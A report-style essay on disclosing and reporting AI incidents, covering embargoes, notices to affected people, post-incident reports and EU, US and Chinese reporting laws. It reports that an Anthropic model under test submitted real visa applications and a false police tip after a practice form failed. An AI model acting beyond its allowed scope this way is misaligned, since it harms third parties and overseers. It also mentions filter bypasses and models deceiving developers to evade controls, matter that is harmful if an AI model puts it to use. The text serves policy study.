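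Coordinators such as CERT/CC manage disclosure when a software flaw affects several companies, and could do more of this for AI. But a shared embargo is more likely to leak as more companies join. If each of 30 companies has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. With three companies it would be about 6 per cent. Publication must also wait for the slowest company, unless the coordinator sets a date at the start.

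When a software vendor releases a patch, attackers can study the changed code, find the weakness and use it on products that still have it. Fixes to hosted AI models reveal less because, as Cattell and colleagues note, users usually can't tell which version they are using. A developer can therefore install a new filter without showing what it blocks, and its competitors can install their own a few days later. The developer of an open-weight model can't hide a fix this way, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

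A public record matters because outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem after the developer changes the model, and the company can then say that it was never serious. The finder should save the requests, outputs and times before reporting anything.

### The dispute over ninety days

An embargo protects people only while few others know about the fault. In 2026 software maintainers began to doubt that faults under embargo were still so little known, because so many people were searching the same code with the same AI tools. Their dispute is about ordinary software faults that AI finds, but disclosure of flaws in AI systems would rely on the same assumption.

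Greg K-H (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, says different groups were reporting the same fault within the few days it took to merge a fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a case in which a second researcher independently reported a serious fault nine hours after the first. The first researcher had shared a fix publicly but told only a closed group why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and published it, which ended the embargo.

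In a simple model, other people find the same fault at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and the chance that at least one has found it after *t* days is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If there is one rediscovery a year on average, the chance over 90 days is about 22 per cent, so a 90-day embargo will probably hold. If there is one every ten days, the chance is 50 per cent after a week and 95 per cent after a month, and rediscovery is nearly certain by day 90.

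Several maintainers decided that keeping AI-discovered bugs secret was no longer worthwhile. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, was "sorely tempted" to assume that anything found with a language model is easy for others to find. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public", in a message that Peisach (2026) quotes in *Documentation*. The kernel project then changed its instructions to require people to report such bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The stated reason is that these findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers", according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

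In the mailing-list discussion, ROI AI (2026), writing from a company's sales address, argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put pressure on them and show attackers where the flaws are. It had also sent about a dozen reports to one project without being told that any was a duplicate. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer AI-written reports, so the lack of such notices is little evidence that nobody else had found the same flaws. Bachmeyer added that secrecy slows the repair, and that a criminal may be the next to find the flaw and could exploit it while everyone else keeps quiet.

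ROI AI has a commercial interest, but its main point is sound. A duplicate report shows that two people know about a fault, while publication reveals it to everyone. The evidence of rediscovery also comes mostly from famous projects that thousands of people search for faults. A fault in a little-used program may still stay private for months.

Kaufman would keep embargoes but make them very short, and shorter still as AI speeds up repairs. Project Zero is moving the same way. Silvanovich has announced that its deadline, still 90 days, will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. On 3 November 2026, its public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, showed 57 faults reported that year that vendors had fixed, 36 of them within 60 days and 19 within 30. Another six were past the 90-day deadline and still open. At those speeds, a 60-day limit would have expired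 without a fix in 27 of the 63 cases, and a 30-day limit in 44. Vendors may work faster when they have less time, and the count leaves out 44 newer reports still within their deadline. Even so, unless vendors speed up a great deal, the details of many more faults would become public before a fix.

Shorter disclosure deadlines would also require customers to install fixes faster. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that they may have only hours between publication and the first attacks, in a month when Microsoft released more than 600 fixes. In an article presented in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for governments, vendors and emergency response organisations to coordinate disclosure and patching nationally and internationally. Without this coordination, a shorter deadline may only move the delay from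 vendors to customers such as hospitals.

### Does an embargo suit an AI flaw?

In one respect, secrecy is more valuable for AI flaws than for software flaws. Someone who learns which request defeats a filter only has to type it, while an attacker who learns that a photo viewer mishandles large images still has to write a working attack, even if AI now does most of it. If the student posted her request on the Friday, people might start using it on the photo app that evening.

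The embargo could also be short, because users of a hosted model have no patch to install. The owner of the photo app could switch off edits of people within an hour of reading the student's message, so ninety days would be far too long to allow for that step. Repairing the filter might take more than ninety days.

An embargo on publishing details that lasts until the flaw is fixed may never end. Google and OpenAI both say that some model problems have no complete or direct fix, and even a good new filter lets some harmful requests through. Companies shouldn't use the lack of a fix as a reason both to refuse reports and to demand silence. The finder and the company should agree on a publication date at the start, and the company should use the time before then to reduce the harm as far as it can.

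Secrecy is also pointless when the people causing the harm already know how to do it. By Saturday night, thousands of the photo app's users know what to ask for. On X, people asked Grok for bikini pictures in public replies, where anyone could copy the wording. Keeping such an incident quiet mainly prevents the people in the pictures from learning about it.

The pharmacy case involves no attacker. The chatbot gives about 67 wrong doses a day, so it would give about 470 during a seven-day embargo and about 6,000 during a 90-day one. A parent who hears about the fault can stop relying on the chatbot, and nobody can use the information to hurt a child. Cattell and colleagues make a similar point about a model that an auditor has certified as fair but that later turns out to be biased against a group nobody tested. Members of that group need to know so they can change how they use the model.

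The Linux rule is harder to apply to a closed AI model. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* argues that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, and Kaufman argues that an embargo limits who can help. Both are right about code that anyone can read and repair. But outsiders can't retrain a closed model or rewrite its filter, so publishing the student's exact request would let more people abuse the photo app without adding anyone who could fix it. Outsiders do need a warning so that they can protect themselves.

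### A warning without the instructions

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product is affected, and when the deadline expires. It withholds the technical details and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. The announcement is mainly meant to tell companies that build on the product that a fix should be coming, so that they can ask for it.

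Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. A notice that leaves out how serious a fault is may cause needless panic, and Google is not neutral when it announces faults in competitors' products. But the list also embarrasses Google, since five of the six overdue faults in November 2026 were in its own Android software or Pixel phones.

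Even ROI AI accepted a version of this separation, calling it reasonable to work on a change in public "without going into sensitive details". The separation is harder to make for AI flaws, because a warning can reveal how to exploit them. An attacker learns very little from "This app has a fault in its image software", but any user who reads "This app's filter works only in English" knows what to try. A safe warning describes the harm and what people can do about it, and leaves out the condition that triggers it.

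| Situation | Announce that the flaw exists | Publish how to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's wrong doses | At once | At once, including which medicines, because parents need to know and nobody gains by misusing it |
| The photo app, before anyone has misused it | To the owner and other affected developers at once, and to the public once edits of people are off or a short deadline has passed | After the new filter has held up through a watch period |
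| The photo app, during the weekend | To the public at once | Still after the watch period, because most people don't yet know how |
| A model that gives instructions for making a pathogen | To developers and the authorities at once, and to the public in general terms once protection is in place | Perhaps never in full |

The timing in the table is a judgement, and the second row is the hardest. An early public warning about the photo app would let people take down their pictures, but it would also advertise the app to anyone who wants to undress a colleague in a photo. If the owner switches the feature off the same day, a short delay does almost no harm. If the owner ignores the student for a week, she has to choose between staying silent while the flaw remains and publishing a warning that will lead some people to misuse the app. She can reduce the danger by first asking a coordinator or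 another affected developer to press the owner. If that fails, she should publish the warning but withhold the Turkish request.

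## Telling the people affected

By Monday morning, the photo app's owner knows that its software made forty thousand nude pictures, but most of the people in them don't. Users already know about the pictures they requested, so notifying only users would miss nearly everyone who needs to be told.

The owner has four groups to inform, and each needs different facts.

| Group | What they need to know | How the company can reach them |
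|---|---|---|
| Users who received harmful output | Which answers were wrong, what is right, and what to do now | Account details, or a message inside the product |
| People depicted or named | That the output exists, how far it has spread, how to get it removed, and who can help | Often there are no contact details |
| Operators who build on the model | Which versions and dates are affected, how to find bad outputs in their own logs, and what to switch off until the repair | Customer contracts, or a public notice if they downloaded the model |
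| The public | What happened, and how to check whether it concerns them | Website, press and social media |

Operators need the most technical detail, because only they can link a conversation to one of their own customers. If a developer finds that its model misreads units, it has to tell a pharmacy using the model which version was faulty and on what dates, and provide a way to search for the affected answers. The pharmacy couldn't work out which customers to call from a note about "improved reliability".

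### Harm to people who never used the system

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases, all involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two researchers recorded whom each incident harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The largest category of harm, with 178 cases, consisted mainly of impersonation and the use of someone's work or likeness without permission. All but one of those cases harmed someone other than the user.

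Who is harmed varies with the type of failure. Malicious use was the most common failure, appearing in 198 incidents, and it mostly hurt people other than the users. When users were harmed, the most common failure was an invented fact. The photo app fits the first pattern, and the pharmacy is closer to the second.

These figures probably overstate the share of outsiders. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes, and they assumed the worst case where a report left the harm unclear. Many of the deepfakes were also single fakes by a single fraudster, which this report doesn't count as harmful-output incidents. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, found that most harmed the direct user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but some of it may arise because the earlier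 team used a language model to classify the incidents. There is little doubt, at least, that edited pictures of people mostly harm outsiders, because users rarely ask an app to undress pictures of themselves.

Security advisories work because the customers who read them face the risk and can remove it. A woman in one of the photo app's pictures has no software to update and no reason to visit the company's security page. Li and colleagues make the same objection to safety labels on AI products, because people who never use a product are unlikely to see its label.

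### Breach notices and product recalls

Two older areas of law require companies to tell people about a danger. Articles 33 and 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover breaches of personal data. Product safety law covers recalls, under the General Product Safety Regulation in the EU and the Consumer Product Safety Act in the US.

| | Data breach notice (GDPR) | Product recall |
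|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security breach that destroys, alters or exposes personal data. The company must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is likely to be high | EU: a dangerous product. US: information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard |
| Deadline for telling the authority | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | EU: immediately. US: 24 hours, after an investigation of up to ten working days if the company needs one |
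| Deadline for telling people | Without undue delay | EU: without undue delay. US: no fixed period |
| Contents | What happened, likely consequences, what the company has done about it, and a contact | How to recognise the product, the hazard, what to do at once, and the remedy |
| If the company can't reach people individually | A public announcement | Notices in shops, online and in the media |

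Breach-notice law and recall law are more useful here as models than as rules. None of the three invented incidents clearly requires a breach notice. Nobody broke into the pharmacy's systems, and the schoolteacher's problem is a false statement about him, not a leak of true information. Recall law was written for consumer products, and it is uncertain whether it applies to a chatbot's answers.

The breach rules handle incomplete information well by letting the company report in phases. They also require a firm that processes data for another to tell that other firm without undue delay, and the second firm then tells the people concerned. A developer and an operator could divide the work in the same way. However, breach letters tend to explain what happened to a database and often leave readers unsure what to do about it.

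Recall notices are better at this. In the EU, they must open with the words "Product safety recall", tell people to stop using the product, and give a free telephone number or online service. They may not play down the danger with expressions such as "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations", or by pointing out that nobody has reported an accident. They should also encourage readers to pass the notice on. An AI company could adopt all of these rules now. The remedies carry over less well, because the repair, replacement or refund that a recall offers doesn't help someone whose fake nude is in a group chat.

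### Three days of wrong doses

Suppose the pharmacy had noticed its misread table after three days instead of nine. At the same rates as before, about 1,330 conversations would mention a child's dose, and about 200 of those would contain a wrong dose. The pharmacy keeps logs for seven days, so it would still have all of them. Say 900 of the conversations came from signed-in parents, each with a telephone number on file, and 430 came from guests.

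The pharmacy must choose between warning all 900 people immediately and first finding the about 135 who received a wrong answer. If each conversation takes a minute to check, ten pharmacists need an hour and a half. In that time, parents who give the medicine every six hours would give as many as 34 more double doses. It is better to text all 900 immediately, even though about 765 of them had a correct answer, and then telephone the 135 as the pharmacists identify them.

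The first message could read:

> Our chatbot has told some parents to give a child twice the safe dose of fever syrup. If you asked it about this medicine since Monday, do not follow its answer. If your child has had more than the dose on the packet, call the poison line now, even if they seem well. Otherwise, follow the packet, or call our pharmacists at any hour. Please tell anyone else who gives your child medicine.

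The message omits the cause, which the pharmacy may not know yet and parents don't need that evening. It gives parents a safe dose to go back to, since a frightened parent might otherwise withhold a medicine the child needs. It includes the line about seeming well because an overdose of some fever medicines causes no symptoms at first.

The guests are harder to reach. The website can show a warning to any browser it recognises, but some of the roughly 65 guests who received a wrong dose won't return. The pharmacy can also put up notices in its shops, tell the local press, and use loyalty card records to text everyone who bought the syrup that week. Most of those people never used the chatbot, but EU recall rules already require companies to use the customer data they hold for safety warnings. If a medicine reveals a stigmatised illness, a call would be safer than a text, which could cause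 harm if someone else saw it on a shared phone.

The company should send the first text within about an hour of discovering the problem, as soon as a pharmacist has approved the wording. If it used the GDPR's 72-hour deadline instead, a parent could give another 12 double doses. A few days later, it can send a second notice with the cause, the number of wrong answers and how to complain or claim compensation.

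### A stranger in a picture

The photo app's log doesn't include the names of the women in the pictures. The obvious way to find them is face recognition, but that would mean collecting biometric data about forty thousand people whose photos have already been misused.

Face matching would also work badly. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search for one face among ten million profile photos would produce about 100 wrong matches. Even careful staff would tell some women about nude pictures of somebody else.

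The law doesn't require such a search. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that has no need to know who someone is does not have to gather more data just to comply with the regulation. The owner also shouldn't ask the user who uploaded the photo about her, because that user may be the harasser and the question would reveal that someone is looking into it.

Sometimes a company can identify the person in a picture without examining anyone's face. A user may have uploaded a screenshot that includes the person's username. On X, Grok's pictures appeared in replies to the original post, so the company knew which account had posted the photo. X could have written to those account holders, who were often the people shown, instead of leaving many of their complaints unanswered.

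A private message about a nude picture looks like a blackmail attempt, so the company has to give the person pictured a way to verify the message, such as a case number they can check through a victims' charity. The company should never attach the picture. If the person may be a child, the report should go to child protection services, not to a social media inbox.

For everyone else, the owner can publicly announce what happened and let people come forward to check whether they are affected. A woman takes a live selfie, software compares it with the stored pictures, and the company then deletes the selfie. Requiring a live photo makes it harder for a stalker to search for someone else. With the same error rate and 40,000 stored pictures, about a third of the women who are in none of them would get at least one false match, since 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.33, so a trained person has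 to confirm each match before anyone replies. This seems the best arrangement available because it lets each woman choose whether to know, but it reaches only people who hear the announcement and suspect that it concerns them. The owner should share hashes of the pictures in the meantime.

The search company has the schoolteacher's name, but it still has to find the right man, since it has already confused him with someone else of the same name. It should write to him at home, because a letter to the school would spread the accusation further. The parents and employers who read the false summary also need a correction, and the company can use its logs to help find them.

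### What a post-incident report should contain

Notices to individuals have to be short, so the full account belongs in a post-incident report, which lets operators, researchers and the people harmed check whether the company understood the event. The best-known test case for such a report in this field is an earlier Grok failure.

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. It also wrote graphic descriptions of the rape of a policy researcher in Minnesota, whom it named. Four days later, xAI explained on X that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and turned off the account's public replies at about 3.15 that afternoon. They ran the system with different instructions removed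 and identified three as responsible: to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok added hateful posts to threads that were already hateful.

| A good report contains | xAI's account |
|---|---|
| A timeline from the first harm to containment | Start and end of the faulty update, 16 hours apart, but no time for the first harmful post |
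| The cause | Yes, down to the wording of the instructions |
| Why the company's checks missed it | No |
| The number of harmful outputs, and how the company counted them | No |
| Who was harmed, and what the company did for them | A general apology, with no mention of the people Grok had named |
| What has changed, and evidence that it works | Deleted instructions, tests on simulated threads and more monitoring, but no test results |
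| What happened to promises made after earlier incidents | No |

The last and most damaging omission from the July account is what xAI's monitoring team was doing overnight. xAI had promised in May 2025 that a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The account also doesn't mention a line in Grok's published instructions, added days before its removal on 8 July, that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Readers can't tell whether that line had any effect.

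xAI did explain the cause well, though. Its explanation was quick and specific, and anyone who runs a chatbot could learn from the three instructions. OpenAI's longer account of its flattering update better explained why the checks had failed. xAI published nothing comparable about the images of undressed people six months later.

A company's report on itself also needs an outside check. After some of its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic engaged METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks. It intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Few companies could arrange this for every incident, but it would suit the worst incidents.

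### Visa forms and a false police tip

In 2026 an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the model sent one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

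The case is small and the applications hurt nobody, but it shows why direct notice matters. Only the department could confirm from its own records that it had processed none of the applications. The same was true in Philadelphia, where another Anthropic model had filled in a form on a police website as if it had information about an unsolved murder. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

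Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) named the State Department within hours anyway. Letting affected parties choose whether to be named is still a sound default, because a company that has harmed someone shouldn't also publicise their name against their wishes.

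Philadelphia's police criticised the delay. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified on 7 October. Most of the 81-day delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and shortening that part would take better monitoring. Anthropic could have shortened the last week or two just by emailing the police sooner.

### What organisations do in practice

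*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article representing each entry. An AI model extracted all reported responses and sorted them into 32 types. It found responses in about seven in ten entries, and the final analysis covers 6,893 entries. The ranges below are across the three databases, and an entry can count in several rows.

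| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, other payments or limits on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support, including help for victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% |

None of the 32 types is specifically for telling the people affected. Such a notice could fall under incident reporting, users' rights or support for victims, so the study can't show how often people are told.

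The avoidance and denial category covers companies that publicly reject responsibility, deny the harm or refuse to act. It also covers reported silence, long delays and concealment of a known harm. Popchanovska and colleagues treat these responses separately from measures that reduce risk, because denial protects a company's reputation while delaying the information that regulators and courts need. A company can respond in both ways. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI switched the service off in Italy and also said it believed it was complying with the law.

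Popchanovska and colleagues consider their count of denial, 3 or 4 per cent, a likely underestimate. News outlets report public denials but rarely write about a company that stays silent. The roughly 2,800 entries without a response can't be used to correct the count, because they include articles that describe no AI incident.

The sorting is reasonably reliable. A second AI model checked a sample against the articles and judged 87 per cent of the extracted statements faithful, and the labels agreed with each of two human annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. But the study records what the press reported and doesn't verify that companies did what they announced. Popchanovska and colleagues also state that they do not measure whether any response reduced harm, so the table can't show, for example, that investigations work better than refunds.

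### Liability, alarm and imitation

Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and the most serious is liability. As Hoefer notes, a candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. Lawyers therefore tend to advise saying as little as possible.

Silence is a poor defence if the facts come out anyway, as they often do when a court orders a company to hand over its records. A parent who gave a double dose on Thursday because the pharmacy kept quiet on Wednesday also has a stronger claim than one whom the pharmacy warned. A company can partly protect itself by keeping the warning separate from any discussion of fault. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, so fixing the filter shouldn't count against the photo app's owner, though the owner's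 description of who knew what still could. In aviation, US law goes further and keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. AI companies have no such arrangement, and one that covered their own reports would need limits, because otherwise a company could keep evidence out of court by publishing it in a report.

The best evidence on candour comes from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues reported in 2010 that the rate of lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and the study had no comparison group, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. But there was no sign of the surge in lawsuits that hospitals had feared. It is much less clear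 whether this would hold for an AI company with forty thousand victims and no prior relationship with any of them.

A second worry is that a notice would cause alarm. If the pharmacy emailed two million customers, it would contact 10,000 people for each wrong answer, and some would stop trusting good advice or learn to ignore its warnings. That is a good reason to narrow the notice but not to withhold it, since the logs allow the pharmacy to write to just 900 people and name the medicine and the dates.

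The concern that disclosure will encourage imitation is more justified for images. Requests to Grok rose sharply after Musk posted a picture it had made of him in a bikini, although a joke from the site's owner invites copying in a way that a warning doesn't. A public notice can leave out the request that worked. A private message to the woman in the picture doesn't teach anyone how to make another, so the risk of imitation is no reason to withhold it from her.

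Police may ask a company to wait, for instance while they identify someone who is using the pictures for blackmail. The company should agree only to a short delay with a fixed end date and get the request in writing. It can use the time to take down the copies it controls and prepare the messages.

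## Reporting to authorities

The photo app's owner may also have to report the forty thousand pictures to a public authority, depending on where it does business, how large its model is and how the law classifies the harm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information sharing* is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge, usually voluntary, between companies, researchers and governments. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. *Incident response* is containment, repair and recovery. The photo app's owner would be sharing information by warning a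 competitor that filters often fail in Turkish, reporting by filing a form with an authority about the weekend's incident, and responding by switching off edits of people.

A company can report an incident on time and still leave the harmful feature running. The authority receiving the report may also lack staff who can act on it, so the forum wants governments to build their capacity to respond alongside any duty to report. It also wants information sharing between companies kept separate from reporting to authorities, because companies will tell each other less if a conversation can trigger a legal obligation.

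The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Jailbreaks count as weaknesses, so a member can warn the others about a trick that defeats its safeguards before attackers try it on them. The forum reports concrete safety improvements in the first year but gives no examples. The agreement focuses on the most serious risks of the most advanced models, such as help with weapons, so members are unlikely to use it to share information about a filter that lets through nude pictures.

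### What the laws require

The main reporting rules written for AI come from the EU, two US states and China.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No routine publication |
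| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Act: without undue delay. The Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
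| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | Illegal content that the provider discovers | No fixed number of hours | The relevant government departments | No routine publication |

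All these deadlines are longer than a company should need to contain the harm.

### Europe's two duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, credit decisions, education and policing, and AI that keeps a regulated product safe. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

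The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they would have applied, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new timetable for three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it can't cover any systems until the postponed sections apply, because they define which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, dates the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules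 only if someone substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *Digital Omnibus Finalizes 8 Compliance Changes* (2026).

The guidance on Article 73 does not appear to be final. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka still called the guidance a draft after the Omnibus. The draft narrows the definition of a serious incident. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if the interference is significant and large-scale, such as credit scoring that shuts out people with names from certain regions. The search assistant's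 false statement about one schoolteacher would not meet that threshold, even if it ended his career.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk* to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). By default, this class includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the Act began more widely (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)).

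The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, translates "undue delay" into specific reporting deadlines. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, presumably because an attacker may still be inside the system. Each period starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If the owner of a photo app uses the developer's model and doesn't tell the developer about an incident, the period may not start for months.

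The first report under the Code gives the dates, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in those events and what the developer has done. The developer can report the root cause later. While the incident is unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It keeps its records for at least five years. Several similar incidents can share one report, so a developer whose model produced many harmful images would not have to report each one separately.

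### California and New York

The two state laws use the same definitions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets at the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm
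- the developer loses control of the model, and this leads to death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

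Both laws began with wider reporting triggers. Amendments to California's bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly legislative analysis. The original New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, required only "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version copies California's definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report after it decides that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition stops a company from postponing the deadline by never reaching a decision.

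New York can fine a developer that fails to report up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT also says that neither law defines companies that only use, host or build on other people's models as developers, so the pharmacy has no duty under either. The state laws may not last, because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that the administration considers too burdensome.

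California's portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, takes confidential reports from anyone, including members of the public. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review the rest. The form must also include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A woman in one of the photo app's pictures could not show that her case qualifies.

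### China's single duty

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. The duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and has no minimum number of victims or computing threshold. The TC260 guide also grades incidents by severity and calls for the more serious ones to be reported immediately.

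This is the broadest of the five triggers, and it goes far beyond protecting people from harm. Illegal content in China includes political speech, so the article that requires a company to act on sexual images also requires it to act on a chatbot's criticism of the government. Other countries could adopt the same sequence of steps without the list of forbidden subjects.

### What Washington requires

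The US had no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour when Reuters reviewed the law in September 2026. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that apply to some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Breach laws apply if personal data leaks. The FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety. A company may have no duty to tell anyone about alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no breach, injured consumer or effect on investors. A bill in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

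In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications its model had sent to the State Department, the White House took action that headlines called a reporting mandate. Without a statute, such a mandate has to rest on the government's existing powers or on companies' agreement, and a later administration can withdraw it more easily than one set by statute. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary practices the same month. Such guidance binds a private company only if a contract, regulation or order adopts it.

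Software makers in the EU have a firmer duty. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The maker of the faulty photo viewer would have to report an attack on a single law firm, but the photo app's owner would not have to report forty thousand nude pictures, because the app's own security is intact.

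### One hundred thousand images

Suppose a company trains its own image model and offers it worldwide. In one week, users make 100,000 sexual images of real adults who have not consented. Nobody dies, nobody breaks into the company's systems, and the model produces only what users request.

| Rule | Must the company report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | The duty has not started, and a general image generator is not on the high-risk list |
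| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Probably, within 15 days, if the model counts as one with systemic risk | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and perhaps serious harm to mental health |
| California and New York | No | None of the four kinds of incident fits |
| China | Yes, if the public there can use the service | The content is illegal |
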